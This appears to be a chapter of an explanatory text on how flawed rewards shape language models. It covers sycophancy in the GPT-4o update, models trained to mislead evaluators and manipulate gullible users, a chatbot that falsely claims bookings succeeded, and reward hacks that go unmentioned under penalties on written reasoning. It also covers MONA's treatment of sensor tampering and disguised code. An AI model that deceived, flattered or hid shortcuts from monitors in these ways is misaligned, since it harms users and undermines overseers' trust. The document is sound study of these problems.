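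If a check accepts some wrong answers, a developer can't discover the errors from the training data alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the check gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same answers, rewards and updates. No program given only a record of these can tell the two worlds apart, however much data is collected. A drift penalty can't guarantee a solution either, because it depends only on the policy and the check.

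Moya and colleagues conclude that the developer needs separate information about correctness. A preference model can provide some, to the extent that its scores track correctness, but whether this helps depends on how the reward uses those scores. Suppose that style X still passes the check 60% of the time, but a third of the answers that pass are wrong, so only 40% of its answers are correct. Style Y passes 50% of the time, and all of those answers are correct. Y is now more accurate, and the sum with β = 0.2 chooses it. Counting approval only for answers that pass, with the same β, chooses X, and so does requiring 60% of answers to pass, although both rules protected accuracy when the check was sound.

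In this example, the preference model scores Y higher for its style, without detecting the errors, and Y happens to be more accurate. Someone has to examine a sample of accepted answers to learn which situation applies. Moya and colleagues used such audits to adjust training. In one language model, reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline in correctness.

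## The ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up ratings

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means pleasing or agreeing with a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and no program can check most of ChatGPT's answers.

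### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses several reward signals to score answers during training. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

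A new signal can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight of the old one, because training optimizes the weighted sum, as in the choice between styles X and Y. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how far the optimum moved, because the company didn't publish the weights or any ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time to see what each contributes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they were the main one.

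OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The April update may therefore have changed how the ratings were used in training.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy.

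OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test couldn't have exposed the problem on its own, because it measured the same kind of approval that training had raised. Suppose that 5% of conversations involve a user with a mistaken belief. In all other conversations, both models get a thumbs-up 80% of the time. When the user is mistaken, the old model corrects the mistake and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while the new model agrees and gets one 90% of the time. The overall rate rises from 79% to 80.5%. A model that had become slightly more helpful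 everywhere could produce the same rise, so a developer can't tell from the test result which change happened.

Evaluations of mathematics and coding don't depend on users' ratings, but they would also miss this change if their questions rarely included a user's mistaken opinion. The testers' unease was useful because they were paying attention to tone and their opinions were not part of the A/B test.

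OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and offer some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI had also announced that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### The same experiment with published weights

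Meta ran a similar experiment on its chatbot and published the reward weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. They trained a model to predict which answers would receive one, and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

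| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to end conversations, since people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

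Before this training, hearts had looked like a good measure. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to collect hearts, the predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. When Han and colleagues did train for hearts directly, the prediction still held and hearts went up, but the helpfulness score went down.

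Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1 because they had separate helpfulness scores and read the conversations, whereas a developer who looked only at hearts would have released the version with a weight of 0.3. They suggest that a future version could count hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, like the rules that give credit for approval only when an answer is correct.

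### Evaluators with little time to check

Neither company could count how many answers were true. Two experiments from 2024 measured more clearly what human approval didn't reflect, though they used language models that are now old and small.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known solutions. One language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

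The training reward was a substitute for human approval. For the questions, the researchers used two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts than true correctness did (0.59 versus 0.49).

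| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, model of public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before, so they hadn't become careless.

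The trained models had become better at defending wrong outputs. On the reading task, one model invented statistics that convinced an evaluator. On the coding task, the programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easier to find.

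Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning by itself was probably not to blame. The difference came from rewarding what evaluators were likely to approve instead of what was right.

### When only a few users are easily swayed

The second experiment from 2024 tested whether sensible users would outvote the rest, as a developer might hope. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it.

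When every user rated answers this way, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to sway and described them to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in other ways.

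The majority of users who aren't gullible offer so little protection because the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives a separate optimum for each prompt, including any information the model has about the user. The proportion of gullible users doesn't appear in the formula. If the model can recognise them, their small number only delays learning, because fewer of them appear in training.

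The change is also harder to detect when the model targets only a few users. After training in which 2% of users were easy to sway, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into training, the scores on these tests improved, but the model was almost as harmful to the users it targeted.

Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. In a ticket-booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk people out of the trip instead of lying.

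Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected such problems, and some of their simulated users were unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward harmful answers, but it shows that a developer can't rule out the problem by establishing that such people are rare.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The ticket buyer is satisfied because they don't yet know that the booking failed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if the rating comes after the outcome. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot can see all the features, but the shopper can't. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

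Suppose the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and gets a value of 0. If it claims that one of them is 8K, the shopper buys it, rates the chat highly and ends up with a value of −1. A model trained on ratings given at the end of the chat made this sort of false claim. As its training went on, satisfaction rose while the true value to shoppers fell below zero.

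The alternative was to have a language model simulate the purchase and its result, then give the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it contains errors, as long as those errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. For example, the chatbot can change what a shopper expects from a television but not the television's actual resolution.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot once before and once after finding out whether the product met the requirement.

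| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost equal, so an A/B test that ended with the chat would have found little difference between the two chatbots. Judging by outcomes has its own drawback in tasks with many steps, which the MONA experiments address. It is also hard to do for many ChatGPT conversations. The consequences of advice about a marriage, for example, may take years to appear and are difficult to simulate.

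Data from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions at odds with their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

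The pattern changed when the conversation showed signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when people had acted or made judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt it wasn't really theirs. But ratings were still above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false, so a later rating helps only if the person has learned something in the meantime.

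This evidence is weaker than an experiment because Sharma and colleagues didn't know how the same people would have rated a different answer, and people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. As with the 2% of simulated users, cases this rare would hardly affect an average over all conversations.

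### When approval favours agreement

Experiments also suggest that people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, but the answers also made them less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

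However, approval doesn't always favour agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a preference model makes sycophancy more common. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under the drift-penalty formula, sycophancy increases exactly when the average of exp(score/τ) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections.

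This average gives extra weight to the highest scores, especially when the penalty τ is small. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and half correct the mistake. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are dull and score 0, while 10% are charming and score 3, so they average 0.3, less than the corrections. With a strong penalty, τ = 10, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 49.6%. With τ = 1 the share rises to 64%, and with τ = 0.5 to 94%, because training makes the charming answers much more common. A developer who compared only the average scores, or tested only a strong penalty, would wrongly expect weaker penalties to reduce agreement too.

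The researchers tested how often preference models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a preference model to pick the best of several new answers. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest.

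Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with τ = 1, subtracting 0.57 brings the share of agreeing answers back to 50%. The correction only restores the starting model's level of sycophancy, and it requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement. A model in training might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers didn't test the correction in training.

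They also conjecture that preference models will favour agreement more when the person rating an answer also wrote the prompt, because that person may share the mistaken belief the answer agrees with. Hired evaluators usually rate answers to other people's questions, whereas ChatGPT users rate answers to their own. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings would be more prone to reward sycophancy than the older feedback from hired evaluators, but nobody has yet tested this on the GPT-4o data.

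### What users notice that other signals miss

Removing user ratings from training would also remove information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the user is often the only one who knows what the question was really about. At Meta, a ten-percentage-point rise in a new user's share of thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

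The best evidence for this view concerns written comments. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. They asked two language models to improve each answer, once with the user's comment and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%.

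When only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who replaced users with such a judge would often reward the answer that still had the problem.

The exact percentages for real conversations are uncertain, because the program that decided whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human checker. It did much better on a second set of answers, into which the researchers had inserted errors. In that set, the larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors when given a comment and 86.3% without one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real comments because they expressed personal wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, that didn't apply to everyone who might ask the same question.

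A developer can learn what to fix from a written comment, while a thumbs-down only lowers the reward. Suppose that 80 of every 100 thumbs-down ratings are for factual errors and 20 are for unwelcome truths. A developer who reads the conversations behind these ratings will find many real faults. A model trained on the ratings as a reward can avoid the 80 only by getting more answers right, which may be beyond its ability, but it can avoid the other 20 straight away by agreeing with the user.

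## A playful-style reward and a penalty on written reasoning in commercial models

In November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar with users. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used the words in metaphors, and any single use was harmless. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to a reward.

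### The reward for a nerdy style

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One option, "Nerdy", added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward for answering in that style. To find out why the model was mentioning goblins, OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers containing those words.

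That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured the words. A slight preference may have been enough to make them more common. If an answer with a goblin scores 0.05 higher and τ = 0.02, the drift-penalty formula multiplies its odds by e^2.5, or about 12. The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the word and scoring the same answers again would show whether it did, though training would make goblins more common in either case.

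OpenAI does not report whether human ratings trained this signal. It could have come from people's judgements of style or from written instructions to another language model, so this case may involve human approval less directly than the sycophantic update, which used thumbs ratings.

The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other conversations. But OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

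These findings are compatible. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.013% to 0.13% without it. Both rates have risen tenfold, and the rate with the prompt is still about 77 times the rate without it.

### How the goblins spread

The same network produces every answer, so an update that makes goblins more likely in Nerdy conversations also changes parameters it uses elsewhere. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives this effect for preference models. After a small update on one example, the change in an unseen answer's score depends on the inner product of two gradients. A gradient lists how strongly each parameter affects a result, and the inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The same calculation applies to the probabilities in a language model.

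Suppose a parameter u adds to the log odds of a response mentioning a goblin in every conversation, and a second parameter v adds to them only when the Nerdy prompt is present. An update that raises both by 1 raises the log odds by 2 with the prompt and by 1 without it, which multiplies the odds by 7.4 and 2.7 respectively. OpenAI observed nearly equal growth with and without the prompt, which would require almost all the change to be in u.

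A habit doesn't always spread this evenly. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained a model using only prompts that named a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, and it learned to answer in German. It also answered in German when prompts named other chatbots, but much less often.

The other route is through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns the word by imitation, even if nobody rewards it any more. Suppose 5% of the reused answers come from Nerdy conversations, and 10% of those mention a goblin, compared with 0.1% of the rest. About 0.6% of all the examples then mention goblins. If the developers drop the Nerdy prompt when they reuse the answers, a model that imitates the examples will mention goblins in ordinary conversations about six times as often as the old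 model did.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, along with unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the habit spreading through the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the reward, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause and may have been trained with the same reward.

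OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added a stopgap instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

A word filter works on a model's habit of mentioning goblins because the habit involves a specific word. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that models can also pass on goals and values through their written reasoning, even when developers try to filter them out.

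### What the shaping theorem leaves open

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is about the returns of policies and includes no assumptions about how a learner generalises, so a designer can't use it to predict whether a reward in one context will change behaviour in another. The Nerdy reward also did not have the potential-based form, because it scored some answers to a prompt higher than others.

A reward confined to Nerdy conversations would leave the best answers elsewhere unchanged if a model could choose its behaviour for each prompt separately, but a network may be unable to do this. Suppose 10% of training prompts are Nerdy, and mentioning a goblin adds 1 point to the reward on those prompts and subtracts 0.05 points on all others. The best policy mentions goblins only in Nerdy conversations. But if a network must behave the same way on every prompt, its best policy is to mention goblins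 in every answer, which gains an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055 points per prompt.

A potential-based term would not cause this problem. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking, including among the policies that a limited network can represent. It could still change behaviour elsewhere for a while, because its updates change shared parameters.

Rewarding one trait can change quite different traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time in three language models, then measured all the others. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

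Some of these effects would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the effects of fine-tuning, its best forecasts correlated only about 0.35 with the results. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also produced different side effects, so a developer can't rely on tests of one to predict the effects of the other.

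### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which Google accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

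| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in the number of terms, and one piece of reasoning can contain several, so it doesn't measure the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The last row is a share of the reward hacks, not of all answers. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have gone from about 11 to 46, a roughly fourfold rise, while openly discussed ones would have gone from about 89 to 80, a fall of only about a tenth.

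In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened without the penalty if shortcuts earned a higher task reward.

### Scoring a report in place of behaviour

If a developer penalizes a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt passes a check 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90%. The developer can subtract 0.5 from the reward either when the reasoning mentions a shortcut or when the model takes one.

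| What the model does | Check alone | Penalty on the mention | Penalty on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the check alone, taking a shortcut is optimal whether or not the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Penalizing the mention makes only the mentioned shortcut suboptimal, so the developer loses a warning without getting an honest attempt. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the unmentioned shortcut never incurs it.

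Penalising the shortcut itself can make the honest attempt best, but only if the developer can detect enough shortcuts from the work. If the penalty is 0.5 and the developer detects a fraction d of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.5d on average, so the honest attempt is better once d exceeds 60%. A larger penalty does help here, and raising it to 1 lowers that threshold to 30%.

If the penalty for mentioning the shortcut were potential-based, the model would get the 0.5 back by the end of the answer. A shortcut would then earn the same reward whether or not the model mentioned it, as it does with the check alone.

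However, a tie doesn't guarantee that the model will mention its shortcuts. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), three language models learned to exploit faulty rewards that scored only their outputs. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the word limit in the prompt. The models exploited these rewards in 87% of cases on average, but another model that monitored their reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was up to three times too long.

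Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about its prompt, while training changes what it produces. They therefore had a language model describe what the reward favoured, based on past answers and scores, and added this description to the prompts during training. The trained models then discussed the faulty reward more openly, and monitoring improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

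These results offer an alternative explanation for unmentioned shortcuts in general. They explain Google's result less well, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in Google's comparable run without access to the reasoning.

### When a grader can see the reasoning

Letting graders see a model's written reasoning changes the optimal policy only if it changes the score. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done this while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it expects that this would happen under enough training pressure.

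Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Access to the model's written reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking the affected grader scored only 1.5% of training attempts. But OpenAI's measurements couldn't rule out a small effect, such as a lower score in the rare cases where the model mentioned a harmful goal. If such mentions occurred in 0.1% of the affected attempts, that would be 15 in every million attempts overall. Because companies train models on so many attempts, even a penalty this rare could teach a model to stop mentioning such goals, and a general test of monitoring might not detect the change.

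The review also notes that training on outputs can affect reasoning, and that later models can inherit problems from reused answers. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one source of pressure on it, but these two remain.

### Side effect or changed optimum

The model's mentions of goblins outside Nerdy conversations may be a side effect of training, with no change in which ordinary answers are best. A developer could test this by removing the goblins from ordinary answers, changing nothing else, and scoring both versions with the reward used for ordinary conversations. Continuing the training without reusing old answers would provide further evidence.

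| Explanation | Score after removing goblins | Goblins after much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect that training can correct | higher | fade |
| Network can't separate the two contexts | higher | remain |
| Ordinary reward also favours goblins | lower | remain or increase |

If removing goblins doesn't change the score, they may persist because no reward discourages them. OpenAI's published evidence supports the idea that they spread from the Nerdy training, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

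The case for a changed optimum is stronger for Google's penalty. If the penalty lowers a solution's score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the same solution must score higher without the mention. The observed behaviour could still be partly a side effect, because Hunter and colleagues found that models also drift during training in ways that don't depend on the trait being trained. Rewarding mentions instead of penalising them would help to separate the two. A response to the reward should reverse, whereas general drift should continue in the same direction.

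Researchers can also test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded. In July 2026, OpenAI published an experiment that gave a model different beliefs about what its grader and other authorities preferred. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, while its response to differences between the other authorities changed much less. The same method could test why a model uses the word "goblin". If it kept using the word after learning that its grader disliked it, the word would probably be a habit left over from training, but if it stopped, it would more likely have been using the word to please the grader.

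## Approval as the only source of foresight: the MONA experiments

In most of the cases so far, designers had some other goal, and approval either helped the learner reach it or led it away from that goal. Some researchers instead want approval to determine the policy. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training from human comparisons, proposed this in *Approval directed agents* (2014) as an alternative to goal-directed machines, which look for actions that bring about a certain outcome. If the designers describe that outcome slightly wrongly, a capable machine will pursue the wrong outcome, perhaps by means that nobody foresaw.

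*Abstract approval-direction* describes an alternative in which the agent takes the action its human operator would rate highest after reflection. The operator judges the next action and doesn't have to describe an ideal future. Christiano expected such an agent to do most of what a goal-directed agent could, with a goal that is easier to define and less sensitive to mistakes.

The overseer still has to think ahead, because whether a chess move is good depends on where it leads. An approval-directed agent therefore gets its foresight from the overseer, whereas an ordinary learner gets it from rewards that arrive later.

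### Replacing future reward with an estimate

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest

immediate reward + γ × (expected return from the next state)

A MONA agent picks the action with the highest

immediate reward + (overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness)

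The overseer can be a person, a preference model or another language model. The training algorithm never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, but the agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. Knox and Stone's maze robots that used a discount factor of 0 learned similarly, from human approval alone.

With a perfect estimate, the agent loses nothing by being short-sighted. The Bellman equation gives the optimal value of an action as

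Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V\*(s′)

If the overseer's estimate is exactly γ × expected V\*(s′), the immediate reward plus the estimate equals Q\*(s, a). An agent that picks the action with the highest total in every state therefore follows a task-optimal policy.

A less capable overseer can still help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer estimates only how well they would do themselves from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the overseer in every state. For example, the overseer might turn left at a junction out of habit and get 5, although they could get 8 by turning right. An agent that imitated the overseer would turn left, while a MONA agent would compare the two estimates and turn right.

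### When the estimate is wrong

MONA is closely related to potential-based shaping. Suppose an agent receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its reward r and considers only the current step. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the highest r + γΦ(s′). This is MONA with Φ as the overseer's estimate of how good each state is.

The two methods differ when Φ is wrong. For a far-sighted learner, later steps cancel an undeserved bonus, so the task-optimal policy stays optimal. A MONA agent doesn't count those later steps, so the overseer's mistake becomes part of the policy. In the dead end with a potential of 10, the far-sighted learner eventually stopped waiting. A MONA agent would get an approval of 9.9 for waiting and about 1 for leaving, so it would wait as long as the overseer kept giving those scores.

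Small errors can also add up. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the perfect one. The agent may overrate a bad action by δ and underrate the best one by δ, so its choice can be worse than the best by up to 2δ. If this happens at every step, the total loss can reach 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it can reach 20.

An imperfect overseer's approval can still guide an agent better than an accurate forecast of a faulty reward. Suppose an agent can start one of three plans, none of which earns immediate reward.

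| Plan | Future reward that sensors will record | Value to the designers | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar method that works | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Tampering with the sensors | 12 | −5 | 1 |

An ordinary learner with enough experience chooses to tamper, whereas a MONA agent chooses the familiar method. That method is worth 2 less than the best plan but 13 more than tampering. The MONA agent avoids tampering even if the overseer doesn't recognise the third plan as tampering, as long as the plan's first step doesn't look useful.

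But an overseer who predicted the recorded reward perfectly would give tampering an estimate of 12, and the MONA agent would then tamper too. The proof that a perfect estimate gives the optimal policy applies to any reward, including a faulty one. MONA therefore protects against a faulty reward only if the overseer approves of actions for reasons other than the reward they eventually produce.

### What the agent gains by influencing the future

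Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they stop at the current step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing to collect a reward later.

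In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious software by email. Its developers scan outgoing code and penalise anything suspicious. Ordinary training could teach the agent to disguise the code, since disguised code still makes money later. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for disguising the code only if that looked useful to the overseer at the time. It probably wouldn't, even if the overseer had never considered that the agent might disguise code.

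The theorem leaves one incentive in place. The agent still benefits from making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Ten copies of an easy test

The researchers tested MONA on a two-step coding task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how many cases they covered. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

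Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores. MONA trained each step only on its own score, whereas in ordinary training the program's score also influenced which tests the model learned to write.

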